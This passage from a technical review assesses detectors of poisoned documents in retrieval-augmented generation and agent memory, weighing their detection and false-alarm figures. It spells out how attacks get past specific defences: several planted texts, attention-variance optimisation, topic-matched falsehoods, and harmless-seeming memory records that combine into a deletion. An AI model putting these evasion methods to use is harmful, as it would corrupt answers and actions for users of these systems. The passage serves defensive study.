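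The random queries probably changed only the threshold, while the scores still came from the original log, so the AUROC couldn't change. Gowda instead attributes the constant AUROC to the encoder, which supposedly determines the shape of the score distribution. But if the detector had scored entries against the new queries, each entry's closest query would have been different, and the AUROC would have been very unlikely to stay identical to three decimal places. The experiment therefore shows that a bad threshold can make a detector fail even when its ranking is good, but it is weak evidence that the ranking stays good when the query log changes. For AgentPoison, whose planted entries most resemble queries that contain the trigger, the AUROC did fall, from 1.000 to 0.822.

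The 13.8% FPR is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Gowda's paper. The main results give MEMSAD an FPR of 0.00, and a separate validation with 1,000 clean entries per trial puts the upper confidence limit for the FPR at 0.4%. An operator with 1,000 clean entries would expect about four false alarms at that limit and 138 at 13.8%.

The same drift affects detectors outside RAG. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for language models. Its clean scores are lower and more variable on open-ended summarisation than on structured tasks. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.874 on summarisation, but a threshold set on another kind of prompt would be wrong for summarisation prompts.

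An operator can recalibrate the threshold as the queries change, but a threshold set only on recent data is noisy, and older data may be out of date. Gowda derives a best length for the window of recent queries, proportional to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is the drift per step. For σ = 0.04 and Δ = 0.0001, this gives about 54 queries, multiplied by an unknown constant. The formula assumes slow drift, so it doesn't cover a sudden change of subject or an attacker who floods the log with chosen queries.

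### A blocked attack is not a right answer

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, calibrated six detector scores on 500 clean queries for an intended false positive rate of 1%. Three of the scores describe a graph of the retrieved passages, and the others are the lowest retrieval score, the dispersion of the retrieval scores and the gap between them. When a score crossed its threshold, the system declined to answer. The attack used PoisonedRAG texts on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and the system retrieved five passages per question.

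With one planted text per HotpotQA question, 60 answers contained the attacker's target, and the score-gap detector intercepted 59 of them. With five planted texts per question, it intercepted none of the 96 such answers, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. A single planted text probably stands out because its retrieval score is far above the others, whereas five planted texts fill all five retrieval slots and have similar scores. On Natural Questions, the detector intercepted 32 of 64 with one planted text and 1 of 92 with five.

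The threshold itself worked as intended, since the score-gap detector flagged 1% of 200 new clean HotpotQA queries. Loosening the threshold to an intended FPR of 20% didn't help either, as no detector intercepted more than 4 of the 96. The lowest retrieval score had an AUROC of 0.000, so every poisoned set of passages looked safer than every clean one. Reversing the rule would have caught them all, but Dahal and Xiong didn't reverse it because an operator wouldn't know to do so before seeing the attack.

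Even when the detector catches a planted text, the user gets no answer. Under exact match, a strict standard, the model answered 16 of the 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with clean retrieval and 9 with one planted text. Declining to answer can't add to those 9 correct answers, and it removes any that the detector flags. Dahal and Xiong don't report how many correct answers their detectors blocked. An attacker who wants to stop the system from answering, as with BadRAG's refusal passages, can do so by setting off the detector.

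The figure of 59 out of 60 also overstates the number of attacks stopped. In 14 of the 60 cases, the answer contained the target string even with clean retrieval. A language model used to judge all 100 answers classed only 35 as clearly endorsing the target and nine others as uncertain. A defence can also prevent the attacker's answer without producing the right one. When asked which festival in Jharkhand is associated with cattle worship, a model answered "Govatsa Dwadashi", but the attacker's target was "Pongal" and the right answer is "Sohrai".

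Removing suspicious passages and answering from the rest avoids refusing to answer, but it can remove good evidence. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested a filter that looks for groups of similar passages close to the query. Without the filter, 57.6% of attacks succeeded when at least one planted passage was among the top five, and the model answered 32.8% of clean questions correctly. Removing the most suspicious group every time cut attack success to 16.7%, but accuracy on clean questions fell to 19.2% because genuine passages about the same fact also form groups. A second version used a different embedding model and removed the group only above a threshold set on clean queries. Its accuracy on clean questions was 31.5%, but 33.1% of attacks succeeded.

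If ten of every 10,000 queries retrieved planted passages, removing a group every time would prevent about four successful attacks but lose about 1,360 correct answers. Using a threshold would prevent two or three attacks and lose about 130 correct answers. Removing a group every time is therefore worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 330 times the harm of a lost answer, and using a threshold is worthwhile only if it does more than about 50 times the harm.

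## What do signals from inside the language model or from other documents add?

A planted text that reads like a genuine relevant document is hard to detect with a text-based score. But to succeed, it must change the model's answer, and this effect may leave traces in the model's computation. Researchers have looked for these traces in the model's activations (the vectors its layers compute), its attention weights (which show how much the model draws on each earlier token as it produces a new one) and its uncertainty about the next token. Other methods compare the retrieved documents with one another or check how they entered the document store.

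### Outlier tests on a summary

A detector can check how documents affect a model without knowing which question the attacker is targeting. In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) had Llama-3.1 8B summarise five documents and tested three quantities for outliers: the activations of the last layer, an embedding of the summary, and TokenSAR, an entropy-based measure of the model's uncertainty. The method needs no examples of attacks because its reference set is ten summaries of different combinations of clean documents. For activations and embeddings, the score is the distance from the centre of the ten reference points.

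The outlier test is Grubbs' test, which statisticians use for small samples. It flags a value more than G standard deviations from the reference mean, where

G = ((N − 1)/√N) × √(t² / (N − 2 + t²))

N is the number of reference values and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. For N = 10 and Levi's significance level of 10%, t is 3.36 and G is 2.18.

Levi took 100 HotpotQA questions, each with five documents, and replaced one, two or three of the documents with PoisonedRAG texts. The test caught 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned sets, or 80.5%. It caught the same number whether the model wrote a summary or answered the targeted question, so an operator could run the test with summaries before anyone asks the question.

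Of the three quantities, TokenSAR was an outlier in all 2,010 detections, and the other two added no further detections. These counts don't support Levi's conclusion that the quantities partly complement one another. TokenSAR is also convenient for operators because it requires only the model's output probabilities, not its weights.

The study didn't measure false positives. If clean values follow a normal distribution, the test on each quantity would flag about 7% of new clean sets. The test on embedding distance could flag many more because, as with Xian and colleagues' anchors, the reference vectors score lower than new clean ones would. If all 768 components of the embedding varied independently, a new clean summary would be about 11% farther from the centre than the reference summaries, and the test would flag anything more than about 6% farther. Real embeddings vary in fewer independent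 directions, which reduces the problem, but ten reference summaries are still very few.

### Changes in perplexity within a document

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed RAGuard, which tests for outliers in the wording, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. It retrieves 15 texts instead of five, to bring in more clean ones, and splits each into two halves. GPT-2 then computes the log of each half's perplexity. For example, if the perplexities are 20 and 60, the logs differ by log 3, or 1.10. RAGuard flags a text if this difference is unusually large in either direction, if the higher of the two logs is unusually high, or if the text is unusually similar to the query. The thresholds are percentiles from 1,000 texts sampled from the store, so the method needs neither attack examples nor access to the model that answers.

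Across five datasets, RAGuard detected 92% to 97% of PoisonedRAG texts and flagged 2% to 10% of clean ones. The perplexity tests alone detected 89% on Natural Questions, 65% on MS MARCO and 71% on HotpotQA. The similarity test alone detected 70%, 20% and 50% on the same three datasets.

The false positive rates are less reliable. Cheng and colleagues report that on Natural Questions, the perplexity difference and similarity tests together flagged 40% of clean texts, but the full method flagged only 2.8%. The full method adds a third test and removes any text that fails at least one of the three, so it can't flag fewer texts than the first two tests do. The description of the similarity threshold is also incomplete. If the threshold were the 97.5th percentile of similarity among random texts from the store, the 15 best matches out of 2.7 million would nearly always exceed it, whether clean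 or planted, so the experiments must have used some other reference.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on answer accuracy, but with five passages the bound given by their published formula never exceeds about 3%. The proof multiplies the probabilities of passing the three tests as if the tests were independent, although two of them use the same pair of perplexities.

GPT-4 and human annotators rewrote the planted texts to test RAGuard on topic-matched poison. RAGuard missed 4% to 8% of GPT-4's versions and 1% to 2% of the human ones, which were easier to catch than the original attack. Apparently, neither set of rewrites removed what RAGuard responds to. Kumar and Sahaym's test suggests that this is mainly the question copied into PoisonedRAG texts. The copied question raises a text's similarity to the query and probably also makes the text's two halves differ, but a topic-matched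 text doesn't need to include one.

### How much attention one passage receives

If one planted passage among ten overrides the other nine, the model presumably draws on it more than on the rest. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in its Attention-Variance Filter. In one example, the question is how many of the Sagrada Família's six planned central towers have been completed. The correct answer is five, but the planted passage gives it as three. The tokens "3", "of" and "6" in that passage each received more attention than many of the genuine passages did in total.

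The filter works as follows:

1. The model answers the question using all the retrieved passages. The filter averages the attention weights over all layers and heads (the parallel attention units in each layer).
2. For each passage, it adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens, either all of them or only the 5 or 10 that receive most. It converts the totals to percentages that add up to 100.
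3. It sorts the passages by these shares and runs the model again, because models tend to pay more attention to text near the end of the prompt.
4. If the variance of the shares exceeds 26.2, it removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation.
5. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or when it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes could be planted.

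If ten passages each receive 10% of the attention, the variance of their shares is 0. If one passage receives 25% and the others share the rest equally, the variance is 25, just below the threshold. At 26%, the variance is 28 and the filter removes the passage. But if five planted passages receive 14% each and five genuine ones 6% each, the variance is only 16, so the filter removes nothing even though the planted passages receive 70% of the attention. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that most of the retrieved passages are clean.

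The method sets its threshold from clean data, so it needs no attack examples, but it does need attention weights. GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so the researchers computed attention with Mistral-7B instead, which meant running a second model.

The filter did best against prompt injections, in this case instructions to give the target answer. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it cut the attack's success rate against Llama 2 from 88.2% to between 1.6% and 5.0%. Its largest accuracy gain over competing defences was about 20 percentage points, with Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, where it reached 77.2% and the better competitor reached 57.0%. With Llama-3.1 on the same questions, the filter reached at most 44.2% and that competitor reached 61.0%.

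False passages without instructions are closer to topic-matched poison, and the results for them are weaker. On Natural Questions with Llama 2, PoisonedRAG texts succeeded only 5.8% of the time without any defence. In its best setting, the filter lowered this to 3.6%, but accuracy under attack fell from 56.8% to 51.8%. In another test, the detector received a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question and labelled the one with the higher variance as poisoned. It was right 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions, the figure ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and on how many tokens the detector counted. These figures are noisy because the test included only successful attacks, which were rare on that dataset.

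The researchers also repeated the false claim within each PoisonedRAG passage to strengthen the attack and match the length of genuine passages. Stating the claim only once might draw less attention.

When Choudhary and colleagues optimised planted passages to keep the variance low, up to 35% of attacks succeeded. They tested only 20 questions per dataset, so 35% is seven questions. Each question took up to 10,000 seconds, and the attacker needed the model's internals and the exact genuine passages. They consider such attacks impractical for these reasons, but 10,000 seconds is less than three hours, which an attacker interested in one valuable question could easily spend.

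### Confident answers from planted text

*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B became more certain of its answers when planted texts contradicted the genuine ones. When two of five documents were PoisonedRAG texts, the model assigned higher average probabilities to the tokens of its answers, so the poisoned answers had lower perplexity than the clean ones. Its answers also varied less over ten runs. A detector that treats uncertainty as suspicious would therefore rate the poisoned answers as safer.

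Levi suggests that planted texts raise the model's uncertainty, but Levi's test flags unusually low values as well as high ones, so its results could reflect either a rise or a fall. Ren and colleagues used questions that require the model to combine facts from several documents, whereas a PoisonedRAG text states its answer outright. That alone could explain the model's confidence. If so, a genuine document that states the answer clearly should have the same effect.

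Their detector, D-SCAN, combines several measures of how evenly the model spreads its attention. For the document-level measures, it divides the attention each document receives by the document's length and converts the results into shares w₁ to w_K that add up to 1. It then computes their entropy:

H = −Σₖ wₖ log wₖ

When five documents receive equal shares of attention, the entropy H of those shares is 1.61. If one document has a share of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, H falls to 1.23. Ren and colleagues call this fall attention collapse. A linear classifier combines document-level and token-level measures, and the operator must train it on labelled clean and poisoned examples.

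With ten generated answers per question, D-SCAN reached AUROCs of 0.934, 0.833 and 0.906 on three datasets. With one answer, which requires no extra generation, it reached 0.874, 0.801 and 0.881. The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, whether the context was poisoned. Without any training on attacks, it reached AUROCs of 0.854, 0.788 and 0.850, and its F1 score was higher than one-answer D-SCAN's on all three datasets. Much of the poison was therefore recognisable from the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether attention reveals poison that can't be recognised that way.

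Dividing by length may also produce some of the signal. According to Choudhary and colleagues, a PoisonedRAG text is about half as long as a typical genuine passage. At half the length, it would have twice the density even if it received the same total attention. Two such texts among five would lower H from 1.61 to 1.55 without having any extra influence. D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer. Ren and colleagues count this as a strength, and for an operator it is, but it is also consistent with D-SCAN responding to the form of the planted text rather than its effect on the answer.

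### A classifier trained on activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on the language model's activations rather than choosing a particular signal in advance. It collects the activations at the last token of the prompt from every layer, and the network learns to place those from poisoned answers close together and away from those of correct answers. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label. The method needs poisoned examples and access to the model's internals. It requires no further generation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and the check takes about two milliseconds.

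Across five language models and three datasets, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers, with false positive rates of 0.1% to 7.0%. On HotpotQA, it still detected 97% to 99% of them when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. It did about as well against two other attacks. Tan and colleagues suggest that operators build new training sets as new attacks appear.

These results come from cases that are more clearly divided than those an operator would face. The poisoned class contains only answers that match the attacker's target, and the other class only correct answers. This leaves out attacks that partly worked and ordinary mistakes made with clean documents. When Ren and colleagues tested RevPRAG on their own data, which included failed attacks, its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75.

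In Tan and colleagues' own comparison, a text classifier also did nearly as well as RevPRAG, which uses activations. They trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to recognise the planted content. RoBERTa caught 95% to 98% of it, with false positive rates of 2% to 7%, while RevPRAG caught 97% to 99%, with false positive rates of 1% to 2%. Using activations reduced false alarms on two of the three datasets but hardly improved detection, because the wording alone was enough to identify most of the texts.

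### Words that matter to the retriever

GMTP measures influence on the retriever instead of on the model that answers. It looks for the often nonsensical tokens that some attackers insert to bring a document close to the target queries. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* describes how to find them:

1. The detector computes the gradient of the similarity between query and document with respect to each token's embedding. A large gradient means that the token has a strong effect on the similarity.
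2. It selects up to ten tokens with the largest gradients.
3. It hides each one in turn and asks BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, how probable the original token is.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if the average is below a threshold, by default a tenth of the average for relevant clean documents.

The method needs the retriever's weights and clean query–document pairs, but no attack examples and no access to the model that answers.

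On Natural Questions, relevant documents averaged about 29%, which would put the threshold near 3%, while PoisonedRAG texts averaged 0.02%. With the retriever DPR, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of planted documents in every test. One test used a triggered attack that picks natural-sounding words with a language model, and a perplexity filter removed only 21% to 62% of that attack's documents. A few important tokens can therefore reveal a planted text that reads fairly well overall.

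When there was no attack, this protective filtering reduced nDCG@10, a measure of how well the retriever ranks relevant documents, by 23% to 33% on MS MARCO.

The attacks in these tests all optimised some of their wording for the retriever, but a topic-matched text needn't contain any such tokens. Suppose the five least probable important words in such a text have BERT probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 0.1%, the last for a false name. The average is 18%, far above the threshold. The researchers haven't tested GMTP on naturally written false documents and acknowledge that it may struggle with them. Attackers can't ensure the retrieval of such documents without optimisation, as the researchers argue, but the natural, on-topic documents in the *MIRAGE* experiments still reached the top five for most questions about single facts.

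### Comparing the retrieved documents

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which relies on the tendency of planted texts to resemble one another. It first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and then decides which ones. To make the estimate for questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the passages into two clusters and finds the most prominent terms in the whole set. If more than half the passages contain most of these terms, it assumes that the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise, it assumes that the smaller one is. It then finds the most similar pairs of passages and removes the passages that appear most often in those pairs, up to the estimated number.

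RAGDefender needs no attack examples, no training and no access to the language model. On Natural Questions, with four planted passages for each genuine one, it cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG, which has the model examine each passage separately, only cut it to 69% and took about 12 times as long. Unlike the Attention-Variance Filter, RAGDefender can work when most passages are planted.

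For these questions, however, RAGDefender always removes something, even from a clean set, because both clusters contain at least one passage. If ten news reports describe the same event, eight of them may share most of the prominent terms and form the larger cluster, and RAGDefender would remove those eight. Li, Guo and Xu's filter lost correct answers for a similar reason.

When only one passage is planted, RAGDefender can remove a genuine passage instead. Suppose four genuine passages each have a similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.4 to the planted one. If RAGDefender correctly estimates that one passage is planted, it finds the most similar pair, which is two genuine passages, and removes one of them. Kim and colleagues also test a version for questions that require several documents, which counts passages with unusually high average and median similarity to the others. This version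 would also miss a lone planted passage unless that passage resembled the genuine ones more than they resembled one another.

Documents may also be connected by how they entered the store. The metadata detector in *MemShield* looks for signs of coordinated writes to an agent's memory. These signs don't depend on wording, so topic-matched poison should be no harder to catch than any other kind. The detector also seems to account for most of *MemShield*'s success, since the language-model judge caught far fewer poisoned batches by itself.

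But legitimate bulk uploads, such as a new set of FAQ entries, are also coordinated and could set off the detector. And an attack that needs only one document involves no coordination to detect.

The methods differ considerably in what an operator has to provide:

| Method | Described by | Attack examples | Access | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary outliers | Levi | No | Output probabilities for TokenSAR; weights for activations | One summary per set, plus reference summaries |
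| RAGuard | Cheng and colleagues | No | Text and embeddings | GPT-2 on 15 texts |
| Attention-Variance Filter | Choudhary and colleagues | No | Attention weights, possibly from a substitute model | Repeated runs of the model |
| D-SCAN | Ren and colleagues | Yes | Attention weights | None, or up to nine more answers |
| RevPRAG | Tan and colleagues | Yes | Activations | A small neural network |
| GMTP | *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* | No | Retriever's weights | Up to ten BERT predictions per document |
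| RAGDefender | Kim and colleagues | No | Text and embeddings | Clustering |

### Records that are harmful only in combination

Some planted records are harmless until an agent retrieves them together or a particular context activates them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases for agents with long-term memory and runs it on ten families of language models. The cases cover both of these kinds of record, as well as single records that are harmful by themselves. Checks at the time of storage, such as testing whether a new record is consistent with existing ones, substantially reduced the attacks that used a single harmful record, but didn't reliably stop those that depended on a combination of records or a later trigger.

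As a hypothetical example, one record might state that a team now calls its archive folder "temp", and another that the agent should empty "temp" every night. Each is an ordinary office note, but together they would lead the agent to delete the archive. Either record could correctly receive a normal OOD score, because neither is harmful by itself.

Screening every combination of records at storage would take a lot of computation. A memory of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. After retrieval, five records form only ten pairs, and the detector also has access to the query, including any trigger in it. This supports Gao and colleagues' recommendation to add defences that take account of context instead of relying on a fixed filter at storage.

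The influence signals may not catch these attacks. The Attention-Variance Filter flags passages that receive unusually large shares of attention, but a combined attack spreads its influence over several records. RAGDefender flags records that resemble one another, but the two notes about the folder needn't be similar. GMTP and RAGuard score each document separately.

### A lone falsehood and a truth that dominates

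Suppose a store contains only one document that names the chief executive of a small firm. The name is false if an attacker planted the document and true if the firm published it. Either way, the document is close to the question, receives most of the attention and leads to a confident answer. No other document contradicts it. Unless the model learned the name in training, its activations give no basis for telling the two cases apart, and people use retrieval largely for facts that the model didn't learn. Combining several signals wouldn't help, because the overlap argument also applies to the signals taken together.

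A true document can also look more like an attack than a false one. On the day a company changes its chief executive, the retriever might return one press release with the new name and nine older articles with the previous one. If the press release receives 40% of the attention and the articles share the rest equally, the variance is 100, almost four times the Attention-Variance Filter's threshold. The filter would remove the press release, and the model would name the former chief executive. Choudhary and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the clean passages agree and that at least two of them support the correct answer. They acknowledge that without this redundancy the filter may remove the correct evidence.

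In both cases, the operator needs information that isn't in the retrieved text or the model's reaction to it, such as who published the document, when, and whether an independent source confirms its claims.
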